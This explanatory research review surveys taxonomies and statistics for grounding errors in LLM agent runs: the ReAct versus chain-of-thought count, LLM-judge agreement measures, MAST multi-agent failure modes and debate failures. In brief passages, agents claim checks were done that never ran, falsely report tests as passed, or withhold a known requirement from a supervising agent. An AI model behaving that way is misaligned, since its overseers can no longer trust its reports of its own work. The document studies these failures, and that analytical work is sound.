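# Failure taxonomies that quantify grounding errors in agent trajectories

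## What is a grounding error, and how is one counted?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in steps. At each step the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, a database or a command line, and reads what the tool returns. A grounding error is a step that the returned results do not support. The agent states something no tool returned, misreads a result, or ignores one. Since 2022 researchers have counted these errors by going through records of agents' runs and sorting the mistakes with a failure taxonomy, a fixed list of defined error categories. The published rates vary widely, partly because the agents differ and partly because each research group counts something slightly different.

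### The loop and its record

Most of the agents in these studies follow a design that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. In the older design, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action based on everything it has seen and done so far, and receives the next observation. *ReAct* added thoughts, which are text the model writes for its own use before it acts. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or produce an observation, but it is added to the context, the text the model sees at its next step. A mistaken thought therefore stays in view, and later steps can build on it as if it were an observation.

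The complete record of a run is its trajectory, or trace. An observation is whatever a tool, an environment or another agent returns after an action. With h for thought, a for action and o for observation, a trajectory of n steps is

T = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), where sₜ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, and Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, both describe runs in this way. When the agent writes the thought and action of step t, it can draw on the task description K and on the earlier observations, which Badave and colleagues call the evidence set:

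Eₜ = {o₁, …, oₜ₋₁}.

Most of these papers use the term hallucination, which is broader than grounding error. Badave and colleagues count a thought or action as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the observations so far (Eₜ), the task description (K), or the role of the agent that wrote it. A step is consistent with a source only if every entity, value and claim in the step appears in that source or follows from it. Taken literally, this definition makes the first step of every run a hallucination, because E₁ is empty and the agent has to mention something. The workable version combines the two sources, so that a step is grounded when the observations so far and the task description together support what it claims and what it chooses.

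### Invention, misreading and the ignored observation

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) opens with a run from a simulated online shop. The agent calls a tool for product details and receives a list of T-shirt variants, each marked as available or unavailable. It then tells the customer that there are "11 available T-shirt options", but counting the variants marked available gives a different number.

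This is a misreading, because the agent attributes to an observation information that it does not contain. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, includes plainer cases under the label "observation misuse". In one, the model takes a court decision dated 2018 to be from 2008.

An invention is a statement that no observation or input contains. If the shop agent had given a number without looking anything up, that would be an invention even if the number was right. Badave and colleagues report a case from industrial maintenance in which a user asks whether the water flow in a chiller showed anomalies in a certain week. The detection tool returns an empty result, but the agent that writes the summary says there were anomalies, an error that no one could detect from the answer alone.

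When an agent ignores an observation, it proceeds as if a relevant result had not come in. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) calls this "observational neglect". In its example, an agent sees a knife on a table, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and goes off to search. For 100 such cases from a text-based household game, the researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about the neglected fact at successive moments and compared its scores for the two answers. Before the action, the scores favoured neither answer. After the action but before the result arrived, they strongly favoured the wrong one, and the result then changed them only a little. When the researchers added a plain description of the true state to the record, the agents succeeded markedly more often, so in these cases they could do the task but had failed to take in the observation.

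The table varies the shop example. Only its first row comes from the study.

| What the agent does once the product list has arrived | What kind of error it is |
|---|---|
| Reports 11 available options when the list flags a different number | Misreading |
| Says that the shirts are organic cotton, though no field mentions the material | Invention |
| Orders the blue medium, which the list shows as unavailable, and says nothing of it | Ignored observation |
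| Quotes both prices correctly, then recommends the dearer shirt as the cheaper one | Reasoning slip |
| Calls the order tool without a product number, and the tool rejects the call | Malformed tool call |
| Remarks from memory that polyester is a plant fibre | Factual error with no observation involved |

Real cases are harder to classify, and the taxonomies draw the boundaries between categories differently. The boundary between a misreading and a reasoning slip is probably the least clear. Barke and colleagues give their labellers a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each category, and the one for "misinterpretation of tool output" includes any clear error of computation or logic relative to the output. By that rule, the fourth row is also a misreading. Badave and colleagues have a separate "logical" type for conclusions that do not follow from correct premises, and the T-shirt miscount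 could fit there fairly easily.

Several of the schemes have no separate category for ignored observations, so they give no separate count of them. Barke and colleagues count omitting relevant information as invention, and taking in only part of a tool's output as misinterpretation. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a single class for actions that "misrepresent or disregard" what the agent observed.

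Barke and colleagues use a workable test for malformed calls, which requires the tool itself to return a syntax or validation error. A call with a made-up order number in the right format passes validation, so it is an invention rather than a malformed call. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) groups incorrect, omitted and fabricated parameters as "tool calling hallucinations", so a count under that heading mixes grounding errors with clerical ones.

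Plain factual errors raise a different problem. General knowledge rarely appears in an observation, so a strict definition of invention would count every remark from memory as invented. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) separates statements that conflict with real-world knowledge from cases where the agent invents a tool's output or misunderstands what the tool does. Barke and colleagues instead ask whether the agent relied on the unsupported claim to choose an action or to reach the failing conclusion. Under that test, the polyester remark would not count unless a purchase depended on it.

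A grounded statement can still be false. In the experiments of *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), the usual tool interface returns misleading evidence, and an agent that repeats it accurately says something false without making a grounding error. Badave and colleagues avoid this problem by studying only environments whose tools return faithful observations.

### What fixes a count

Even when everyone agrees on the definitions, the same trajectories can produce very different error rates, largely because the unit of counting can differ. Deshpande and colleagues annotated 148 traces, divided into 1,987 spans, each a single logged unit such as a model call or tool call. They found at least one error in 144 traces (97%) and in 575 spans (29%), and marked 841 errors in all, or 5.7 per trace. All three figures measure how often the agents go wrong, but none is a rate of grounding errors, because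 the taxonomy also covers problems like bad formatting and disobeyed instructions, which make up 353 of the 841 errors. Zhang and colleagues count single decisions instead. They freeze a run just before a risky moment and ask the model for its next action.

Other studies count one fatal step per failed run. Liu and colleagues look for the decisive error, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to a right answer when the run continued from there. Barke and colleagues look for the critical failure, the first error from which the agent does not recover. These will often be the same step, but not always. If a run contains two independent fatal mistakes, correcting only one may not save it, and then the run has a critical failure but no decisive error.

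Either rule leaves out many of the failures that annotators mark. In the T-shirt run, they marked two: at step 3 the agent gave out product information without first checking who the customer was, and at step 7 it miscounted. A web-browsing run from the same study has 22 marked failures but adds only one to the totals. Counting one failure per run is reasonable for someone who wants to repair the agent, but it gives only a lower bound on how often agents misread things.

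The error rate also depends on the denominator. Badave and colleagues had human reviewers label 225 runs by type of hallucination, and the reviewers gave the "procedural" label (a step skipped, or claimed but never done) to 95 of them. That is 42% of all runs, about 62% of the runs with any hallucination, and 38.5% of the 247 labels assigned. The paper's headline uses the last figure.

Shares of failures are the easiest figures to misinterpret. If an agent fails 40 runs in 100, 10 of them through misreading, then misreading accounts for 25% of its failures. If better planning cuts the failures to 20, with the same 10 misreadings among them, the share rises to 50% even though the agent misreads as often as before. Barke and colleagues report their categories as shares of failed runs, so comparing agents by these shares requires some care.

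Error counts also depend on how many labels a run can receive. In Badave and colleagues' study, 48.7% of the runs in which reviewers found a hallucination received more than one type. The chiller run, for example, counts as both procedural, because the agent claimed to have completed a check that produced nothing, and factual, because it asserted an anomaly. Barke and colleagues allow exactly one category at the critical step. With single labels, the category percentages add up to 100%, but an invention that is also a breach of procedure is counted as only one of the two.

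Finally, anyone counting grounding errors must decide whether to read the successful runs. An agent can misread a result and still arrive at the right answer, by luck or because the detail did not matter. Barke and colleagues sampled only failures. Liu and colleagues kept 250 non-hallucinated runs and 443 hallucinated ones, but they define a hallucinated run as one with a wrong final answer, so a run in which the agent invents something and still answers correctly counts as non-hallucinated. To keep the hard cases, they had also discarded every run on which four language models agreed about the diagnosis. The proportion 443 in 693 therefore reflects their selection and does not measure how often agents hallucinate. Yao and colleagues, who made the earliest of these counts, read both successes and failures.

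### Where the labels come from

The categories usually come from open coding, a technique from the social-science method called grounded theory (which is unrelated to grounding errors). Annotators first describe each mistake freely, in words close to the record, and then group the descriptions into categories, so the taxonomy depends on which runs they read. Three annotators did this for Barke and colleagues, comparing and merging their descriptions until new runs revealed no new kinds of failure. They then froze the definitions and applied them to the remaining runs. Liu and colleagues built their categories from a pilot set of 140 runs.

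Reading records by hand is slow, so many studies give part of the work to an LLM judge, a language model that labels a record using definitions in its prompt. The labels depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, includes a prompt for judging whether the agent used the feedback it received. The judge may answer yes only if a later action visibly depends on that feedback, and a different next command is not enough. Another prompt, for judging whether the agent relied on stale information or forgot something, includes a warning that repetition is not automatically an error, since the agent may be verifying something. The labels also depend on what the judge is shown. The prompt that Badave and colleagues print has slots for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate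 slot for the observations. Unless the agent's thinking includes them, the judge has to assess grounding without that evidence.

### Precision, recall and kappa

To score a judge, researchers compare its flags with human ones. A true positive (TP) is a case that both flag, a false positive (FP) one that only the judge flags, and a false negative (FN) one that only the human flags. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP),

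recall = TP / (TP + FN),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the human confirms, and recall is the share of the human's flags that the judge finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low whenever either is low.

Badave and colleagues compared the judge's flags with the reviewer's on 224 runs. Both flagged 141, the judge alone 36, the reviewer alone 12, and neither flagged 35. The judge's precision is 141/177 = 0.797, its recall 141/153 = 0.922, and its F1 0.855. Hallucinations are so common in this set that a judge that flagged every run would have a precision of 0.683, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.812, only 0.043 lower.

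Cohen's kappa corrects for this sort of thing. It takes the observed agreement pₒ, subtracts the agreement pₑ that two labellers would reach if each flagged at their usual rate but at random, and divides by the most that was left to gain:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of the same 100 steps, and 8 of the flagged steps are the same. They agree on 96 steps, 88 of which neither flagged, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.96. By chance, both would flag a step with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance agreement pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.78.

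For the 224 runs above, raw agreement is 78.6% and kappa 0.456. The judge that flags everything gets a kappa of exactly 0.

When a category is rare, raw agreement can be far higher than kappa. One type in the scheme of Badave and colleagues, "referential", covers references to an entity or earlier result that appears nowhere in the preceding steps, so it is close to invention. The judge and the reviewer both found it in 3 runs, the judge alone in 7, the reviewer alone in 14, and neither in 201. They agree on 91% of the runs, but kappa is 0.176. Some of the disagreement may come from the judge's prompt, which describes the type as a mention of entities, systems or tools that do not exist. If an agent cites a reading from a real sensor it never queried, the error fits the taxonomy's definition but not the prompt's.

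## What did the count comparing ReAct with chain-of-thought find?

The earliest of these counts is a small table in the 2022 paper that introduced ReAct. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs of one language model by hand. Hallucination accounted for 56% of the model's failures when it answered from memory and none of them when it could consult Wikipedia. The gap is far too large to be chance. However, the labels included no separate category for misreading Wikipedia, so the zero doesn't rule out such errors.

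### The two methods and the 200 runs

The model was PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. One example is whether Arthur's Magazine or First for Women started first.

A chain-of-thought prompt contains a few solved questions that show the reasoning before the answer. The model imitates this pattern on a new question and takes all its facts from memory. In a ReAct prompt, the solved examples alternate thoughts with commands and their results. Yao and colleagues wrote six ReAct examples, then deleted the commands and results to make the chain-of-thought prompt.

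The ReAct agent had three commands. "Search" returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with a given name or, if no such page existed, five similar names. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and "finish" submitted the answer. The researchers made this search tool weaker than the search systems of the time so that the model would have to work out what to look for.

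"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" scored answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it has the same wording as the reference answer. ReAct got 27.4% right and chain-of-thought 29.4%. The paper then sorted a random sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method as follows.

| Answer | Label | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True positive: correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
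| Correct | False positive: hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Incorrect | Reasoning error: wrong reasoning, including failure to escape from repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Incorrect | Search result error: the search returned nothing, or nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Incorrect | Hallucination: hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Incorrect | Label ambiguity: right answer that did not match the reference precisely | 29% | 28% |

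"False positive" here means a correct answer reached through a hallucination. It has nothing to do with a judge's false positives.

Access to Wikipedia changed how the model failed much more than how often it failed. Many of ReAct's reasoning errors were loops, in which the agent kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, caused these loops. Unhelpful searches also disrupted the agent's reasoning, and it had trouble recovering. The researchers therefore combined the methods by taking the majority answer from 21 chain-of-thought attempts whenever ReAct had not answered within seven steps. This raised accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 33.4% for the majority vote alone.

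### From shares to rates

The hallucination figures come from four separate samples, so none of them is the rate at which either method hallucinated overall. To estimate that rate, we can weight each share by how common successes and failures were. If a is the method's accuracy, s the share of successes with a hallucination and f the share of failures, then

H = a × s + (1 − a) × f.

For ReAct, this weighting gives an estimate of 0.274 × 0.06 + 0.726 × 0 = 0.016, or about 1.6% of all runs. For chain-of-thought, it gives 0.294 × 0.14 + 0.706 × 0.56 = 0.437, or about 44% of all runs. It also works for the other labels.

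| Estimated share of all runs | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning and facts | 25.8% | 25.3% |
| Correct answer, hallucination | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning error | 34.1% | 11.3% |
| Search result error | 16.7% | – |
| Incorrect answer, hallucination | 0% | 39.5% |
| Right answer that exact match rejected | 21.1% | 19.8% |

Each method reached a correct answer by sound reasoning in about a quarter of runs. In about another fifth, the answer was right but its wording differed from the reference. For example, one chain-of-thought run answered "Psych" where the reference was a whole sentence about the series. Counting these answers as correct would raise the two methods' accuracies to about 48% and 49%, and hallucination would then account for 78% of chain-of-thought's remaining failures.

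In the count by Yao and colleagues, hallucination occurred in 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and 0% of ReAct's. Among successes, the rates were 14% for chain-of-thought and 6% for ReAct, and over all runs they were roughly 44% and 1.6%. The claim in an online summary of the paper that ReAct cut the hallucination rate "from 56% to 6%" mistakenly compares chain-of-thought's failures with ReAct's successes, which understates the difference.

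The uncertainty in ReAct's accuracy has little effect on its estimated hallucination rate. *ReAct Prompting*, the researchers' code page, lists an accuracy of 29.4% on 500 random questions instead of 27.4%, which would raise the estimate only from 1.6% to 1.8%.

The size of the samples matters more. If the true share of hallucinations among ReAct's failures were p, the chance of finding none in 50 would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this to 0.025 gives

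p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.071,

so the 95% confidence interval for the zero runs from 0 to about 7%. The corresponding interval for chain-of-thought's 56% is 41% to 70%. Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two methods had the same true rate, puts it well below one in a billion. Even with every share at the less favourable end of its interval, the overall rates would be about 10% for ReAct and 31% for chain-of-thought.

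The difference among successes is much weaker evidence. Yao and colleagues describe 14% as "much higher" than 6%, but these are 7 and 3 runs, each out of 50. By the same test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 32% of the time.

ReAct's failure percentages don't fit a sample of 50 runs. Each run would count for 2%, so every share should be an even percentage, as chain-of-thought's are (8, 28 and 14 runs). ReAct's shares are 47%, 23% and 29%, which add up to 99%. Counts of 24, 12 and 15 out of 51 would give these figures if someone had cut off the decimals instead of rounding, and so would 8, 4 and 5 out of 17. This is guesswork, because the paper gives only percentages, but it matters a little for ReAct's 0% hallucination share. With 17 failures instead of 50, the upper end of that share's confidence interval would be about 20%.

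### What the labellers counted as hallucination

Yao and colleagues say they labelled the runs manually, but they don't give the number of labellers or any measure of agreement between them. The best guide to how they applied the labels is a set of abridged runs in the paper's appendix, which includes at least one example of each label.

In one of these, ReAct invents a fact. The question is which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. The agent searches for San Marco and gets a page about a district of Venice. It then searches for About Time and finds no page with that title. It states that About Time is a 2013 film and concludes that San Marco came out first, which happens to be correct. No observation in the printed run mentions a film, and the page about Venice doesn't mention a game's release. The labellers counted this run as a false positive. If the answer had been wrong,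 they might have labelled the run a hallucination or a search result error, since it fits both definitions.

The labels also aren't consistent between successful and failed runs. In one failed chain-of-thought run, the model correctly gives Danny Green's birth year as 1987 and James Worthy's as 1961, then concludes that Green is older. The labellers called this a reasoning error. In a successful run, the model dates Vanderbilt University to 1873 and Emory to 1836, reasons that Vanderbilt came first, but still gives the correct answer, "Emory". The labellers called this a hallucination, although the model made the same mistake in comparing dates. Successful runs had only two possible labels, so any flawed reasoning had to be labelled hallucination, and the 14% therefore includes some errors in comparing dates rather than false facts.

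Label ambiguity could hide grounding errors too. One question asks for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics. The agent looks up the game, then the psychologist Amos Tversky, and answers "Israeli". The reference answer is "Israeli-American", so the run was classified as a right answer that didn't match the label. But Daniel Kahneman, not Tversky, usually gets credit for the game, so the agent probably identified the wrong man. The printed run omits a step, so it is unclear whether the agent misread something or supplied the name itself.

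The most important gap is in the definition of reasoning errors, which covers any wrong reasoning. A thought that misreads a Wikipedia page could fit there as easily as under hallucination. The labellers also counted loops as reasoning errors, though an agent that repeats a failed search may be ignoring the observation that it failed. The appendix doesn't show how common such cases were. Its one ReAct example of a reasoning error is about planning. The agent needs to find an actress from the musical Hairspray, and it looks up her named co-stars one after another.

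If all of ReAct's reasoning errors were really grounding errors, its grounding error rate over all runs would rise from 1.6% to an upper limit of about 36%. That is still below chain-of-thought's 44%, but with samples this small the difference would no longer be clear. The true rate is presumably well inside the range of 1.6% to 36%, but narrowing it down would require relabelling the runs.

Hallucination also means something different for each method. A chain-of-thought run has no observations, so every fact it recalls is ungrounded. The labellers still judged 86% of the correct runs to have correct reasoning and facts, so they must have checked whether the statements were true. The 56% therefore measures false recollection, and the table has no figure for statements that were true but ungrounded.

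### Does interleaved reasoning explain the result?

Unlike chain-of-thought, ReAct uses a tool and places its thoughts between actions. Yao and colleagues credited access to Wikipedia for ReAct's low hallucination rate and argued that interleaved thoughts improve the choice of actions. To test the second claim, they removed the thoughts and left only actions and observations. On HotpotQA, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 27.4% to 25.7%. On ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent moves and handles household objects, the best success rate fell from 71% to 45%. They did not label any runs without thoughts, so their count can't show whether the thoughts affect hallucination.

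Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati challenged the ALFWorld result in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024). They kept the game but changed the two solved examples in the prompt. One version put all the thoughts at the beginning of each example. Another replaced the useful thoughts with empty encouragement, and a third used examples from a different type of household task. The table shows the percentage of games each model won.

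| Model | Original ReAct | Thoughts first | Empty thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

Three of the four models did better when the thoughts were not interleaved, and all four failed almost completely when neither example matched the task. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct succeeds in the game because the examples are similar to the new task, and that the thoughts contribute little. The evidence on similarity is strong. The claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters is less secure, because Claude Opus dropped from 34 wins (56.6%) to 18 (30%) when its examples contained empty thoughts. Even with only 60 games per version, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

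*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the study, added runs without any thoughts and found that thoughts hurt some models and helped others. A later version of GPT-4 won 70% of games without thoughts and 26.7% with them, while Claude Opus won 43.3% without and 56.6% with them. The paper also revised GPT-3.5-Instruct's original score to 50.7%, which shrinks that model's gain from putting the thoughts first. *ReflAct* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Agents without thoughts had the most failures that no other method shared, but ReAct also failed some games that the same model won without thinking.

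None of this overturns the hallucination count. Bhambri and colleagues measured success in a game and in online shopping, and did not run HotpotQA. Their "thoughts first" agent still acts and receives observations, whereas the chain-of-thought model in the 2022 count had no tools. The task probably matters too. In ALFWorld, a plan made at the start can work for the whole game, but in HotpotQA the next search often depends on what the last one found.

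*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about the country in which the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The page about the ride doesn't give the country, so the system has to learn that Mack Rides built it, then look up that company. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-3: one with no retrieval, one that retrieved passages once, and one that retrieved more after each sentence of reasoning. They then checked the reasoning by hand for factual errors on 40 random questions from each of four datasets. The version with no retrieval made the most errors, and on HotpotQA interleaved retrieval led to half as many errors as a single retrieval. This supports the direction of the ReAct finding with a different model, and it suggests that interleaving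 reduces factual errors when it improves what the system looks up.

### Counts on later models

No one appears to have repeated the full 200-run comparison on a later model, and Bhambri and colleagues note that PaLM is no longer in service. The closest study is *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which examined 100 failed HotpotQA runs of ReAct on GPT-3.5 and allowed several tags per run. Bad reasoning appeared in 76 runs, unhelpful search results in 20, an exhausted text limit in 18, an ambiguous or outdated question in 17, and a wrong conclusion from sound steps in 3. The search figure is close to the 23% found in 2022. The study had no hallucination tag and no chain-of-thought group, so it can't be used to check the 2022 finding of zero hallucinations among ReAct's failures. Xu and colleagues also saw loops, in which the agent switched between two failing tools until it reached the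 text limit.

*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023), co-authored by ReAct's first author, Shunyu Yao, classified similar behaviour differently. It tested ReAct with GPT-3 on 134 ALFWorld games and reported a hallucination rate that settled at 22% over repeated attempts. A common error was that the agent believed it was holding an object it had never picked up. To detect hallucinations and inefficient planning, *Reflexion* flagged a run when the agent repeated the same action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. The HotpotQA count would have classed such a loop of repeated actions as a reasoning error.

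Later studies of question answering show that agents of this type do overlook evidence. *Dr3* (2024) examines 112 off-topic answers from 500 HotpotQA runs of a ReAct variant and finds that in some of them the model had overlooked evidence it had already found. Unlike the ReAct table, *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023)
distinguishes hallucinated intermediate answers where the search failed to find relevant evidence from those where the model ignored evidence it was given. The researchers also discarded the question about the goddess Frigg that Yao and colleagues use as their example of a search error, because they found it too ungrammatical to understand.

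*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) still counts grounding errors as reasoning errors. It attributes 45% of ReAct's errors in checking claims against tables to reasoning and 35% to problems with the data. The reasoning problems it describes include neglecting relevant data and, after a failed tool call, drawing conclusions inconsistent with the table.

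## Where do grounding errors fall in taxonomies of multi-agent failure?

A multi-agent system divides a task among several language-model agents that send each other messages. Each agent can misread or ignore another agent's message as well as a tool result, so there are more ways to make a grounding error than in a single-agent system. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy on which many later studies build, has no category for hallucination. It spreads grounding errors across categories that also include other mistakes, so readers cannot total them from the published figures. Two studies from 2026 use categories closer to grounding, but their findings differ on how much grounding errors affect the outcome.

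### Fourteen modes from 150 runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used open coding to build MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three categories. Six experts worked through 150 runs, stopping when new runs revealed no new kinds of failure. They revised the definitions until annotators working separately mostly agreed.

An LLM judge, whose labels matched human ones fairly well, then applied the failure modes to 1,642 runs of seven systems. The systems include ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play the staff of a software company and write a program together.

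| Category | Failure mode | Share of all failure labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
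| | Task derailment | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | 0.85% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

These are shares of the failure labels, not of the runs. One run can receive several labels, and the 14 shares add up to 100% apart from rounding. The judge marks each mode as present or absent in a run, so the fraction of runs with a given mode is its share of the labels multiplied by the average number of labels per run. Reasoning-action mismatch would affect about 26% of runs if that average were 2, and about 53% if it were 4. Some modes also occur in successful runs, so a label doesn't show that the error caused a failure.

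### Why MAST leaves out hallucination

Cemri and colleagues looked for failures that better system design could reduce. They regarded hallucination mainly as a limitation of the underlying model, so they sorted failures by what went wrong in how the work was organised: how the agents communicated, who checked the work, and when the agents stopped.

That is a sensible choice for engineers who can rearrange agents but can't retrain the model. But design problems are harder to separate from model problems than it implies. In the 2022 ReAct count, hallucination fell from 56% of failures to none when the same model gained access to Wikipedia, and adding a search tool is a design change.

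Researchers who want to place hallucinations in MAST have to pick the modes themselves. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, assigns them to conversation reset, task derailment and reasoning-action mismatch, which together make up 22.8% of the labels. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies a related failure under verification. A chain of agents was estimating a probability, and the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the evidence passed to them had any substance. Another of its cases, in which the agents all drifted towards a midpoint, matched no single mode well.

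### Which modes can contain a grounding error?

Grounding errors seem to fit most naturally under four failure modes: reasoning-action mismatch, ignored other agent's input, loss of conversation history, and incorrect verification. Together these account for 27.0% of the labels. The actual grounding error rate could be higher or lower, because these modes also include other mistakes and grounding errors can fall outside them.

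The failure mode that best fits grounding errors is "ignored other agent's input", which Cemri and colleagues define as disregarding, or not adequately considering, what other agents contribute or recommend. Another agent's message counts as an observation, so disregarding it means ignoring an observation. The fit is imperfect because a recommendation can be only an opinion, which an agent may reject without contradicting any fact. The mode also doesn't cover ignored tool results, which are probably more common in most systems.

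Loss of conversation history is harder to classify. The context is unexpectedly cut short, and the agent disregards recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state of the conversation. An observation may no longer have been in the model's context when it wrote the step, even though the full record makes it look as if the model ignored it. Whether this counts as a grounding error depends on whether the evidence set Eₜ includes everything the run has returned or only what was still in the model's context. Better memory management is the remedy when a result is missing from the context, but a model that overlooks a result still in its context needs a different one.

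Reasoning-action mismatch is by far the largest of the four, and it mostly just resembles a grounding error. The definition concerns a discrepancy between an agent's reasoning and what it then does. In the notation for trajectories, it compares the thought hₜ with the action aₜ, while grounding compares both with the earlier observations Eₜ. The two can come apart, as variations on the T-shirt shop show:

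| What the agent does | Reasoning-action mismatch? | Grounding error? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads that the blue medium is unavailable, notes this in its reasoning, and orders it anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Misreads the blue medium as available and orders it | No | Yes |
| Decides to compare prices, then asks for the customer's address instead | Yes | No |

The second row is the most difficult case for counting misreadings with MAST. The agent's action is consistent with its mistaken thought, so there is no mismatch to label. A judge might label a later failure instead, perhaps as incorrect verification, or might find no suitable mode.

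Incorrect verification covers failures to properly validate or cross-check important information. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, ChatDev produces a chess program that passes review because the code compiles, but the program breaks during play because no agent checked it against the rules of chess. If the reviewing agent correctly read that the code compiled, its mistake was running too weak a test, which is not a grounding error unless it also claimed that the game worked. The same label would apply to a reviewer that ran a proper test but misread the observation, taking a failure message for a pass.

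The category "no or incomplete verification" also mixes grounding errors with other failures. It covers a reviewer that runs no tests and admits it, as well as one that runs no tests and falsely reports that they all passed. Even step repetition, the most common failure mode, can conceal a grounding error when an agent repeats a step because it hasn't taken in the result of the first attempt.

### An observation lost between two agents

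Cemri and colleagues illustrate information withholding with a run from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps. A supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username must be a phone number, but it uses the email address anyway and the login fails. It never tells the supervisor about the requirement, and the supervisor doesn't ask what is wrong.

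The two agents stand in different relations to the same fact. The phone agent had the observation and acted against it, so it made a grounding error of the plainest kind. The supervisor's first instruction was mistaken, but nothing it had received contradicted the instruction. To tell the two apart, the evidence set needs an index for the agent. With Eₜᴾ for what has reached the phone agent by step t and Eₜˢ for what has reached the supervisor, the requirement r satisfies

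r ∈ Eₜᴾ, but r ∉ Eₜˢ.

A judge that reads the complete record sees both agents' observations. Judged against this combined set, the supervisor appears to ignore an observation whenever it repeats the instruction, although nobody told it about that observation. Judged against what each agent had seen, only the phone agent is at fault. MAST handles this case well because its "information withholding" mode identifies where the fact was lost. But that mode makes up only 0.85% of the labels, and counting it would not show whether the agent that withheld the fact also acted against it.

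### Evidence errors in failed debates

In a multi-agent debate, the agents all answer the same question and then try to correct one another. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers debates among three, five or seven agents on coding tasks and on questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. In most tasks, the agents first answered alone. They then saw each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers kept the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

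The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance and derived the narrower labels from the runs. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed run and wrote three to eight short descriptions of its errors. The researchers' software then used language models to help sort and merge these descriptions. A run can have several labels. For comparison, the same model listed errors in 500 debates that had ended correctly, without being told the outcome.

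| Category | All 3,211 failed debates | 500 correct debates | Failed debates on the same datasets as the correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 94.9% | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus and decision | 83.4% | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 53.0% | 14% | 53% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 44.5% | 39% | 38% |
| Reasoning and understanding of the task | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | 14.2% | 35% | 18% |

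Errors in using evidence were about as common in correct debates as in failed ones. Among the narrower labels, the widest gap was in "persistent wrong framing", in which agents kept a flawed interpretation after someone had offered a better one. It occurred in 60% of failed debates and 8% of correct ones. Premature consensus occurred in 71% of failed debates and 20% of correct ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that agents make mistakes in both kinds of debate but recover from them in the correct ones.

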